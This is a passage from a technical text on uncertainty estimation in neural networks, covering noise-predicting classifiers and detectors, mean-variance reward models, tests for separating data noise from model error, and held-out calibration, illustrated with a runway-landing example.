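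Kendall and Gal let the network predict the size of Gaussian noise on each logit. The network outputs a logit $f_c$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for each class. The program draws $T$ noisy sets of logits, applies the softmax to each, and averages the results:

$$\hat z_t=f+\sigma\,\epsilon_t,\qquad p=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{softmax}(\hat z_t),\qquad L=-\log p_c ,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. The sampling adds little computation because the network itself runs only once.

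If a classifier with two classes outputs logits of 2 for runway and 0 for taxiway, the runway probability is 0.88 without noise and 0.73 with a noise standard deviation of 2 on each logit. The noise raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.32 if the label is runway and lowers it from 2.13 to 1.29 if the label is taxiway. Predicting noise therefore lowers the average loss on images whose labels often contradict the logits, and wrong labels have less effect, as in regression.

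The program must average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If it averaged the log-probabilities instead, noise would increase the loss whatever the label, so training would push $\sigma$ to zero.

The predicted $\sigma$ is not a usable noise estimate by itself, because only the averaged probabilities can be compared with labels, and different values of $\sigma$ can produce the same probabilities. Logits of 0.97 and 0 without any noise, for example, also give a runway probability of 0.73. The main benefit of the noise output is better training. It raised Kendall and Gal's score for overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.1 to 67.4 on street scenes and from 36.5 to 37.1 on indoor scenes.

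Collier and colleagues also let the noise be correlated between classes. On ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy was 76.7% for the ordinary classifier, 78.7% with independent noise and 79.3% with correlated noise. The test NLL fell from 1.08 to 0.95 and then 0.92, so most of the gain came from letting the noise vary in size. For a collection with 21,843 classes, modelling the correlations needed over 2.2 billion additional parameters, even with a compressed covariance matrix. Sharing most of the matrix between images reduced this to 44.8 million.

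*CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) adds a separate module with a variance output to a classifier that is already trained. The squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the label replaces the squared residual. In tests on medical images, the noise output was higher for a randomly chosen misclassified image than for a randomly chosen correctly classified one 87% of the time on the GLV2 data and 77% on HAM10000. For a second output, meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, the figures were 77% and 86%, so the noise output is not always the better indicator of a mistake.

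### Several annotators per image

With one label per image, the network can learn about noise only from similar images with different labels. Several annotators per image supply a direct target. If 7 of 10 people label a foggy image as a runway and 3 as a taxiway, the loss for a predicted runway probability $p$ is

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p$ = 0.7. Training on the majority label would instead use $-\log p$, which pushes $p$ towards 1 and discards the disagreement. Ten votes are still only a rough measurement, with a standard error of 0.14, so the network has to average over similar images here too.

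The votes measure how much annotators disagree, which can differ from how often they are wrong. In fog, all ten might mistake a taxiway for the runway. For the landing system, comparing their labels with the runway's surveyed position would show whether they were right.

### A set of classes

For a classifier, a bound can be a set of classes that contains the true class with a stated probability. The program adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the required level. If the probabilities are 0.95 for runway, 0.0495 for taxiway and 0.0005 for road, the set for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is runway and taxiway. The landing system could continue only if the set contained only runway. The set depends on the accuracy of very small probabilities, and designers can correct its coverage using held-out data.

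### Variances for the edges of a box

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class score. *An Uncertainty-aware DETR Enhancement Framework for Object Detection* (2025) notes that detectors still lack a comparable measure of how reliable the box's position is. The class score is a poor substitute because standard training fits it to the object's class, regardless of any error in the box's edges. If fog hides the far end of a runway, the class score for "runway" can be very high while the upper edge of the box is wrong by many pixels.

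The remedy is to predict a variance for each of the four box coordinates. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* describes two detectors from 2019 that do this. One used the predicted variances to adjust its detection confidence, which improved its average precision. The other could assign a larger variance to ambiguous boxes, which reduced their influence on training.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies the idea to three-dimensional boxes, with six variances for position and size. The heading needs a different measure of spread, called a concentration, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction. One of the paper's baselines makes each variance a linear function of the distance to the object. Designers of other detectors could use the same baseline, since a variance output that does no better than it has probably learned little beyond distance.

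### The choice of loss for box variances

Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, compared the NLL with the energy score, the loss that Franzoni and colleagues later used for cloud properties. For a true box $z$ and two independent samples $Z$ and $Z'$ from the predicted distribution, the energy score is

$$\mathbb E\lVert Z-z\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert Z-Z'\rVert .$$

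Both losses are lowest on average when the predicted distribution is correct, but they penalise mistakes differently. Suppose the error in one edge is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The table shows how much the expected loss rises when the predicted standard deviation is wrong:

| Predicted standard deviation | Increase in NLL | Increase in energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 pixels | 47.2 | 0.18 |
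| 10 pixels | 1.81 | 1.81 |

The NLL therefore pushes the network strongly away from variances that are too small, and the energy score pushes it mainly away from those that are too large.

Harakeh and Waslander added variance outputs to three well-known detectors and trained them on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Calibration error for the box coordinates is the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Average precision measures detection quality.

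| Detector | Calibration error, NLL | Calibration error, energy score | Average precision, NLL | Average precision, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.0512 | 0.0068 | 37.1% | 40.0% |
| RetinaNet | 0.0242 | 0.0059 | 35.1% | 36.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0049 | 0.0051 | 37.1% | 37.3% |

The energy score greatly improved calibration for two detectors and made no real difference for the third. Harakeh and Waslander trace this to the boxes used in training. DETR computes its loss on many boxes that barely overlap the true object, and with the NLL these large errors led the network to predict wide distributions even for accurate boxes. Faster R-CNN trains mostly on boxes that already fit well, but its variances were unreliable for poorly placed boxes, which were rare in its training.

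For DETR and RetinaNet, the NLL gave better distributions than the energy score when the predicted box was badly placed. Harakeh and Waslander still recommend the energy score because well-placed boxes are at least twice as common. A safety engineer might weigh this differently, since the badly placed boxes are the dangerous ones. Harakeh and Waslander also do not try to separate noise from the detector's own errors.

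A more recent detector, *RiO-DETRv2* (2026), draws rotated boxes and predicts a probability distribution over possible values for each edge and for the angle. On the DIOR-R data, the calibration error was 0.0057 for the edges and 0.0208 for the angle. Ranking the boxes by the entropy of these distributions identified the less accurate ones much better than chance. These calibration errors concern only the most likely interval of values, so they cannot be compared directly with those of Harakeh and Waslander. They are also of little use for estimating the rare, large errors that a bound for 1 miss in 1,000 depends on.

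### An enlarged box

For a detector, a bound can be a larger box that contains the whole object with a stated probability. Each edge moves outwards by a multiple of its standard deviation. To keep the total miss rate at 1 in 1,000, the designer can allow each of the four edges a miss rate of 1 in 4,000. This division is safe even if the errors of the edges are correlated. A box with an edge too far out still contains the object, so only errors in one direction matter and the Gaussian multiplier is 3.48. An edge with a standard deviation of 3 pixels then moves outwards by 10.4 pixels.

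*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) enlarges boxes by margins based on each box's width and height. It suggests that basing the margins on a standard deviation for each coordinate instead would adapt them better to each image. Enlarging boxes doesn't help when the detector misses an object entirely, so a safety argument has to treat missed objects separately.

### Reward models with a variance

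A reward model scores answers written by a language model. It learns from comparisons in which people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

$$P(a\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}},$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores. This is a softmax over the two answers, so it assumes the same fixed amount of noise for every answer. When people disagree, training can only move the two scores closer together.

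A mean-variance reward model, based on a theory that Thurstone published in 1927, outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. The difference between two independent Gaussian values is itself Gaussian, with mean $\mu_a-\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2$. The probability that it is positive is

$$P(a\text{ preferred})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

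Suppose a bland answer and a divisive one both have a mean score of 0, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the bland answer and 3 for the divisive one. People comparing the two prefer each one half the time, so that comparison cannot show which is divisive. But the bland answer beats a poor answer (mean −2, standard deviation 0.5) 99.8% of the time, while the divisive one beats it only 74% of the time.

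### Fixing the scale

Comparisons do not determine the size of the standard deviations. If every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same positive number $c$, the formula becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\mu_a-c\mu_b}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma_a^2+c^2\sigma_b^2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right).$$

With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, the probability is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. It is still 84% if all four numbers are multiplied by 10. Because people compare only answers to the same prompt, $c$ could even differ between prompts, so a larger $\sigma$ on one prompt than on another does not necessarily mean more disagreement.

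One solution is to add noise of a fixed size. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this by averaging the Bradley–Terry formula over the Gaussian difference between the two rewards. The curve in that formula has a fixed width, so multiplying all four numbers by the same factor now changes the probability. In the example, multiplying them by ten raises it from 70% to 84%.

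Another solution is to add information about single answers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, label each answer according to whether its quality exceeds two fixed thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding them and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1 .$$

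For thresholds of −1 and 1 and probabilities of 93.3% and 30.9%, $z_1$ is 1.5 and $z_2$ is −0.5. The standard deviation is therefore 1 and the mean is 0.5.

### An experiment with threshold labels

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer3, where each comparison has several votes, and used the share of votes as the target. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model decided correctly on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. All the models started from the same 3-billion-parameter language model.

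| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, share of votes | 71.7 | **59.3** | 79.4 | 60.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority vote | 75.9 | 57.1 | 77.7 | 60.3 |
| Mean and variance | 73.2 | 57.7 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| Mean and variance, with threshold labels | **80.4** | 58.2 | **83.8** | **61.4** |

The variance output brought no consistent gain without threshold labels. Adding these labels raised accuracy on RewardBench by several points. The gain on PPE-P was small for HelpSteer3, and the simplest model remained the best for MultiPref.

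The experiment does not show that the variance caused the improvement. The threshold labels in the table came from scores that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large language model, gave the answers. None of the three comparison models received these labels, so the improvement may simply come from the extra labels from a stronger model.

It also doesn't show that $\sigma$ measures human disagreement. Each answer received a fixed pair of threshold labels based on another model's score, not repeated judgments by different people, so the spread the model learns partly reflects how hard that score is to predict. Fang and colleagues also discarded comparisons with evenly split votes, which are the most disputed. In a simulation with known means and variances, their method recovered both more accurately than a model without threshold labels, but those labels came from the simulated noise itself.

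### A lower bound on reward

For a reward model, a lower bound can be a value that the reward will probably exceed. At the 5% level it is $\mu-1.645\,\sigma$. Suppose answer A's reward has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and answer B's has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The lower bounds are 0.01 for A and 0.47 for B, so ranking by lower bound selects B. When Fang and colleagues selected the best of up to 64 answers, lower quantiles gave better results than higher ones, but they measured quality with another reward model rather than human ratings.

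Multiplying all rewards by ten would not change this ranking, but it would matter when developers train a language model on the rewards. They usually subtract a penalty if the model moves too far from the original, and larger rewards would make that penalty relatively weaker.

Sun and colleagues found that subtracting a multiple of $\sigma$ worked less well in training than subtracting a measure of how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with other answers' distributions. With the overlap penalty, the language model's answers beat GPT-4o's in up to 54.7% of cases, compared with 49.1% for training with a Bradley–Terry model. The judge was again a model, GPT-4o-mini. The overlap measure rose as Sun and colleagues reversed up to half of the training labels and fell as they reversed more, as a measure of label noise should. It was also higher on mathematical, legal and foreign-language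 texts unlike the training data, so it does not measure noise alone.

A lower bound on the reward protects against different risks depending on what $\sigma$ measures. If $\sigma$ measures disagreement between people, the bound favours answers that few people strongly dislike. *RewardUQ* (2026) instead defines upper and lower bounds for epistemic uncertainty about the true reward, which more comparisons could reduce.

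Using a lower bound is a choice, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) examines a Bayesian alternative in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. For a Gaussian reward, the effective reward is $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $\beta$ = 0.5, answer A scores 1.36 and answer B scores 0.84, so this rule selects A, whereas the lower bound selects B.

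## Testing whether the output measures only noise

As with rewards, the value of a bound on the aircraft's position depends on what $\sigma$ measures. A standard deviation of 5 m may come from fog, from a type of runway that the network has learned badly, or from both. The network outputs a single number in each case, so the designers need tests to find the source.

### Model error inside the variance

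Write the true position as $y=m+\varepsilon$, where $m$ is the true mean for the image and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $v$. The NLL drives the variance output towards the average squared residual, which expands to

$$\mathbb E[(y-\mu)^2]=v+2\,\mathbb E[\varepsilon(m-\mu)]+\mathbb E[(m-\mu)^2].$$

On images not used in training, the noise is independent of the prediction, so the middle term is zero. This leaves the earlier sum of noise variance and squared model error, 9 + 16 = 25 m² in the example. On training images the middle term can be negative, because the network has adjusted its predictions to the noise. If it fits the training labels exactly, the three terms are $v$, $-2v$ and $v$, so the variance is zero. The output can therefore overestimate the noise if the network has learned too little, or underestimate it if the network has memorised noise in the training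 labels.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) derive the overestimate in *One Step Closer to Unbiased Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* and criticise earlier work for rarely checking noise estimates against the true noise. Papers that claimed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty usually reported prediction accuracy instead.

Training several networks does not remove the problem. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained ten networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. Regularisation kept all ten from following the oscillations. Their variance outputs absorbed the resulting error, and their predictions hardly differed because the networks all made similar mistakes. On the left, the usual formula therefore gave high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, when the reverse was true.

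### Removing the average error

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called denoising variance attenuation. It gives each training example its own estimated noise value, multiplies this by a learned standard deviation, and subtracts the product from the label before computing the NLL. After every training step, the program rescales the noise values to have mean zero and variance one. An error that is the same in every example cannot pass as noise, because the noise values must average to zero. For a constant noise level and a large data set, the estimate approaches

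$$v+\operatorname{Var}(m-\mu).$$

Suppose the landing network places the aircraft 4 m too far left in every foggy image. The corrected estimate is then 9 m², which is the true noise variance. If the network instead places the aircraft 4 m too far left in half the images and 4 m too far right in the others, the errors average to zero, and the corrected estimate stays at 25 m². When the noise depends on the input, the method rescales the noise values separately within segments of the data.

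Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simple curve and on depth estimation from photographs, adding noise of known variance to the labels:

| Task | Added noise variance | Estimate with plain NLL | Estimate with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, Bayesian network | 0.5 | 2.41 | 1.12 |
| | 1.0 | 3.20 | 1.87 |
| | 8.0 | 10.35 | 9.03 |
| Depth | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
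| | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.06 |

For depth, the plain estimate is too high by 0.09 or 0.10 at every noise level, which matches the algebra for a fixed model error. Some of that excess may be real noise, since the original depth labels came from a sensor. On curves with input-dependent noise, the corrected estimate was closer to the true value in five of six comparisons, though often by less than the variation between training runs. The method needs a large sample and cannot distinguish noise in the inputs from noise in the labels.

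### Four tests

| Test | Output measures only noise | Output includes model error | Output is overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data with known noise | Equals the known variance | Too high | Too low |
| Repeated measurements of one input | Equals the variance of the repeats | Too high | Too low |
| Training on growing subsets | Stays level | Falls, unless the error persists | Rises |
| Added noise of known variance | Rises by that variance | Also rises by that variance | Rises by less |

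For the synthetic test, the landing team could render images in which the runway is always visible, then add label noise with a variance of 9 m² to slightly hazy images and 1 m² to the rest. The network should output those two variances. It needs to pass this test, but passing proves little about real photographs, which may be much harder to learn.

If the target for one input is measured several times independently, the variance of those measurements estimates the noise directly, without a model. Zhang and colleagues used photographs of faces with an average of 38 age guesses each. Their labels were the averages of these guesses, so the spread of individual guesses gave only an upper limit for the label noise. With 38 measurements and Gaussian noise, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 23% of the variance.

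No camera image occurs twice, but the landing team could look for pairs of foggy images that are nearly identical. For each pair, they would take half the squared difference between the true positions. The average over all pairs estimates the noise variance, with a standard error of about 10% for 200 independent pairs. The two images in a pair must come from different approaches, because consecutive frames show almost the same position through the same fog and would make the estimate far too low.

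For the test with growing subsets, suppose the squared model error starts at 16 m² and halves whenever the training set doubles. With 9 m² of noise, the variance output would behave as follows:

| Training images | Variance output (m²) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 |
| 4,000 | 13 |
| 16,000 | 10 |
| 64,000 | 9.25 |

The curve levels off near the true noise. If a network is too simple or too strongly regularised, its estimate might stay at 25 m² throughout, so the team should repeat the test with a more flexible network. A lower estimate from that network would show that the first estimate included model error.

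Adding noise tests whether the output changes by the right amount, but not whether its starting level is right. In the depth results above, the plain estimate rose by 0.98 when the added variance rose by 0.99, although it was too high throughout. The team can also add noise to the sensor readings. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) added 2%, 4% and 6% noise to the temperature and load measurements for a network that predicts the ageing of insulation material. The aleatoric estimate rose at each step, while the epistemic estimate stayed comparatively stable. With camera images, the team would have to retrain the network on the noisier images, because otherwise the test would also measure how the network reacts to unfamiliar inputs.

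### Kendall and Gal's training subsets

Kendall and Gal ran an early version of the subset test in 2017. They trained a depth network on a quarter, half and all of Make3D's 400 outdoor training photographs, and also tested it on indoor scenes from NYUv2.

| Training data | Test data | Root mean squared error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
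| Half | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter | NYUv2 | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All | NYUv2 | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

The aleatoric variance stayed almost level as the training set grew, while the epistemic variance fell by nearly two thirds. Kendall and Gal conclude that more data cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty. But the aleatoric output could stay level and still be wrong. If the variances are in the same units as the squared error, their sum is only about a fifth of the fully trained network's squared error. This gap would be consistent with the network having much smaller residuals on its training images than on new ones.

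The indoor results also show a limit of the epistemic estimate. Training on more outdoor photographs cut the epistemic variance on indoor scenes from 15.0 to 4.87, although the training set still contained no indoor scenes. That is lower than the 7.73 that the network trained on the fewest photographs gave for familiar outdoor scenes, so a rejection threshold chosen for one version of a network may fail for the next.

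Kendall and Gal also trained networks with only one of the two estimates. Both estimates ranked pixels by reliability in much the same way, which suggests that each compensates when the other is missing.

### Benchmarks of separation

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared four ways of producing many predictions, using a curve with known noise and photographs of faces. The choice of method changed both the noise estimate and the epistemic estimate, although the noise was a property of the data. One method, Flipout, samples random changes to the weights and gave almost no epistemic uncertainty. They rated ensembles best overall, largely by inspecting plots.

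Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, measured the problem in image classifiers using rank correlation, which is 1 if two estimates put all images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12 methods that supply both. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. Nearly all the methods they tested had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the disagreement among human annotators.

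The newest benchmark, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026), gives less discouraging results for regression. The researchers kept the inputs of 13 real tables and generated new targets from known random functions with known noise, so they could calculate both the true noise and the uncertainty that the limited data left about the function. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation with the true values was 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The two best methods use Gaussian processes, models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

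In these tasks, the true noise and the spread of functions consistent with the data had a correlation of 0.42. The two estimates from an ordinary ensemble had a correlation of 0.36, so by this measure they were not too entangled. *HybridFlow* (2025), which proposes a separate model for the noise, treats a correlation near zero as a sign of good separation. By Wizgall and colleagues' figures, however, a correlation of zero can be as far from the true value as one of 0.9.

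Rank correlations ignore scale, which is a serious limitation for the landing system. A network that output a tenth of the true variance for every image would have a rank correlation of 1, but its bound of 3.12 m in fog would be useless. The tests with known or repeated values also check the size of the estimated noise in metres.

### Why the output can be small on unfamiliar inputs

The NLL is a sum over training images. Two networks that give the same outputs for all of those images have the same loss, even if one gives a standard deviation of 1 m for the grass strip and the other gives 30 m. Nothing in training favours the larger value, so the value depends on how each network extrapolates.

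Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained networks on a curve with inputs from 0 to 10. The standard deviation of the true noise grew by another 50% between 10 and 15. Beyond 10, the noise estimates from ensembles and Flipout stayed constant, while a single ordinary network's estimate kept rising. The single network happened to extrapolate in the right direction, but it might not on another curve.

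A network may also discard what makes an input unusual. Wizgall and colleagues note that inputs from unrelated regions can end up with the same internal features as training examples, and no output layer can then distinguish them. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input, reduced this problem. It improved the rank correlation of the epistemic estimate by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that compute the estimate from one network's features, but did not help ensembles.

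Designers pair the noise output with other estimates to fill this gap. Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can flag the grass strip, but Jiménez and colleagues point out that networks trained on the same data differ only because of random choices in training. To measure the variation that such an ensemble misses, they trained more networks on 20 newly drawn data sets and found a larger variance. A Bayesian network is meant to cover all the weights that fit the data, but many practical versions cover only weights close to one solution.

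An input monitor measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, without using the prediction. In Mucsányi and colleagues' tests, one such monitor was the best at detecting corrupted images and gave no information about annotator disagreement. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, and they consider pairing the two a promising way to separate data noise from other uncertainty. However, they had tuned the monitor on images corrupted at the same severity as the test images, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level.

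Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and tested whether the epistemic estimate was higher for red wines. Ranking wines only by their distance from the training data placed the red wine above the white one in 98% of pairs. When they compared only wines at equal distances, an ensemble did best, ranking the red wine higher in 67% of pairs, and the two methods that had led the main benchmark fell to 53% and 55%. A monitor that detects snow on a runway may therefore miss an unusual combination of familiar markings.

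### Training a variance network with a Bayesian network

Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties*, divide the work between three networks:

1. An ordinary network learns the mean with a constant noise level.
2. A variance network learns the squared residuals of that mean.
3. A Bayesian network, starting from the first network, learns an improved mean and its epistemic variance while the noise estimate stays fixed.

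Steps 2 and 3 can alternate, and the program keeps the round in which the model gives the training data the highest probability.

For Gaussian noise, a squared residual $r^2$ follows a Gamma distribution, so the variance network outputs that distribution's shape $\alpha$ and rate $\lambda$. The noise variance is its mean, $\alpha/\lambda$. The correct loss for one example is

$$\log\Gamma(\alpha)-\alpha\log\lambda-(\alpha-1)\log r^2+\lambda r^2 .$$

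The formula printed in the paper divides $\lambda$ by the squared residual in the last term, so programmers should use the density itself.

When the new loss is at its minimum, $\alpha/\lambda$ equals the average squared residual, as with the NLL, so the new loss does not remove model error. Yi and Bessa's derivation assumes that this error vanishes as the amount of data grows. With limited data, any gain in separation must come from the better mean in step 3, which leaves smaller residuals for the next round. Yi and Bessa report better means and successful separation. Their tests include simulated material deformation, for which they ran enough simulations to determine the true noise.

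### Evidential regression

Sampling many predictions is slow. Kendall and Gal used 50 passes through the network per image, which often took 50 times as long as one. Evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues introduced in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), promises both uncertainties in one pass. The network outputs four numbers that describe a distribution over possible means and variances. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) gives the formulas:

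$$\text{prediction}=\gamma,\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

The number $\nu$ acts like a count of the observations behind the predicted mean, so a large $\nu$ makes the epistemic part small.

Critics object that the data do not determine $\nu$. Averaging over the possible means and variances gives a Student-t distribution, which depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha$ = 3, these three outputs give every observation exactly the same likelihood:

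| β | ν | Aleatoric variance (m²) | Epistemic variance (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 1 | 8 |

The total is 9 m² each time, but the division is arbitrary, so a penalty in the loss has to determine it. This penalty discourages large evidence where the prediction is wrong. Jiménez and colleagues cite several analyses which conclude that its strength largely controls the epistemic estimate, so that the estimate's values are meaningful only relative to one another.

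*Deep Evidential Regression* supports its method with a synthetic curve that has the most noise in the middle of the training range. The method appears to separate the two kinds of uncertainty on this curve. That experiment used a different version of the penalty from the paper's others, so it also shows how much the results depend on the penalty. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) offers a broader defence, for classification. In reply to Jiménez and colleagues, it argues that models which predict a distribution over distributions can be trusted locally, provided that their epistemic uncertainty is itself calibrated.

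The benchmarks support only limited use of evidential networks. On ImageNet, evidential classifiers were considerably better than other methods at predicting their own mistakes, a task that requires ranking predictions well by uncertainty but not separating data noise from epistemic uncertainty. In Wizgall and colleagues' regression tasks, the evidential network was among the two worst methods. Its epistemic estimate ranked red wines above white ones in 48% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing, so the landing system should not rely on this estimate to recognise a grass strip.

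### Does the source of the error matter?

When deciding whether to use a position now, the total error matters more than its source. In the foggy-image example, the noise variance is 9 m² and the prediction has a constant 4 m error. The estimated variance of 25 m² includes both and gives a bound of 16.5 m, so the system rejects the position. A perfect noise estimate would give a bound of 9.87 m, and the system would accept the position, although the true error would exceed that bound about 25 times in 1,000. Removing model error from $\sigma$ without correcting the prediction would therefore make the landing less safe. Jiménez and colleagues, who are critical of current separation methods, also note that total uncertainty helps in deciding when to withhold a prediction.

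The source of the variance matters when the designers decide what to change. The radar from the earlier example would reduce the noise from 9 to 1 m², but if the 4 m error remained, the variance would be 17 m² and the bound 13.6 m. Training that removed the error would lower the bound to 9.87 m without new hardware. If all 25 m² were noise, more training would not reduce it. Xu and Fan give a medical example in which a blurred eye scan calls for a new image and an unfamiliar disease pattern calls for an expert.

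*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) argues that such choices require separate estimates, and warns that strict regularisation can make epistemic uncertainty appear in a model's aleatoric estimate. But the designers can choose between a radar and more training without a reliable split for every image. Before the system goes into use, they can compare networks trained on growing subsets and measure the noise from near-identical pairs. During a landing, it is safer to base the bound on the total variance and to treat the epistemic part as a lower limit, as Jiménez and colleagues recommend, with a separate monitor for unfamiliar images.

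## Checking and correcting coverage on held-out data

A bound based on the total variance holds as often as stated only if the variances are the right size and the error distribution has the assumed shape. Designers can check both on labelled images that the network was not trained on, and use some of those images to correct the bound.

### Splitting the data by flight

A full check needs a training set, a validation set, a calibration set to fit the correction, and a test set to measure the resulting coverage. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, split each of 57 data sets into these four parts in the proportions 65, 10, 15 and 10%. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, advise keeping the data for the final check separate from the training and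 calibration data.

Images that share a cause of error have to stay in the same set. Two frames from one approach show the same runway through the same fog, so a network trained on one will look better than it should when tested on the other. The landing team should therefore assign whole flights to a set, or whole airports if the system must work at airports it has never seen. In medicine the unit may be a patient or a hospital. The critical-heat-flux data that Cazzola and colleagues started from contain 24,579 measurements from only 60 sources, so a claim about a new laboratory would rest on at most 60 independent cases.

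### Standardised errors and the calibration plot

For each held-out image, the program divides the error by the predicted standard deviation:

$$z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the variances are correct, the average of $z^2$ is 1. If the errors are also Gaussian, 90% of the $z$ values lie between −1.645 and 1.645.

A calibration plot repeats this comparison at many levels, with the stated coverage on one axis and the observed coverage on the other. Correct intervals give a diagonal line, and intervals that are too narrow give a line below it. Kuleshov and colleagues instead count how many true values fall below each predicted quantile, which also shows whether predictions tend to be too high or too low. Small departures from the diagonal mean little, because even with 1,000 independent cases, the observed coverage of a correct 90% interval typically varies by about one percentage point.

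Dheur and Ben Taieb conclude that neural networks are miscalibrated on many of their 57 data sets, but the paper is unclear about how many. It reports a p-value of zero for most of the data sets but counts only 11 as significant after correcting for multiple tests, even though a p-value of zero would remain significant after any such correction.

The plot is a poor guide to rare misses because coverage levels above 99% take up only one hundredth of the axis. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, point to the expected tail loss, an average over the worst cases. For the largest 1% of standardised errors by absolute value, this average is 2.9 if the errors are Gaussian and 4.5 if they follow a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same variance. Both distributions would pass a coverage test at 95%.

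### Calibrated and useless

Suppose a network ignores the image and always predicts that the aircraft is on the centreline, with a standard deviation of 20 m. If the aircraft positions in the data are Gaussian around the centreline with that same standard deviation, every interval has exactly the right coverage and the calibration plot is a perfect diagonal. But the bound for 1 miss in 1,000 is 66 m, so the landing system would reject every image.

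Designers therefore also report sharpness, which Kuleshov and colleagues measure as the average predicted variance. Sharpness alone can also mislead, since a network can improve it by understating every variance. A proper scoring rule, such as the NLL, accounts for both calibration and sharpness. Its expected value is best when the predicted distribution is the true one.

The table compares three invented networks on data with 95% clear images, where the true standard deviation is 1 m, and 5% foggy images, where it is 3 m:

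| Network | σ in clear air | σ in fog | Average variance (m²) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image | 20 m | 20 m | 400 | 4.41 |
| Accurate position, constant σ | 1.18 m | 1.18 m | 1.4 | 1.59 |
| Accurate position, correct σ | 1 m | 3 m | 1.4 | 1.47 |

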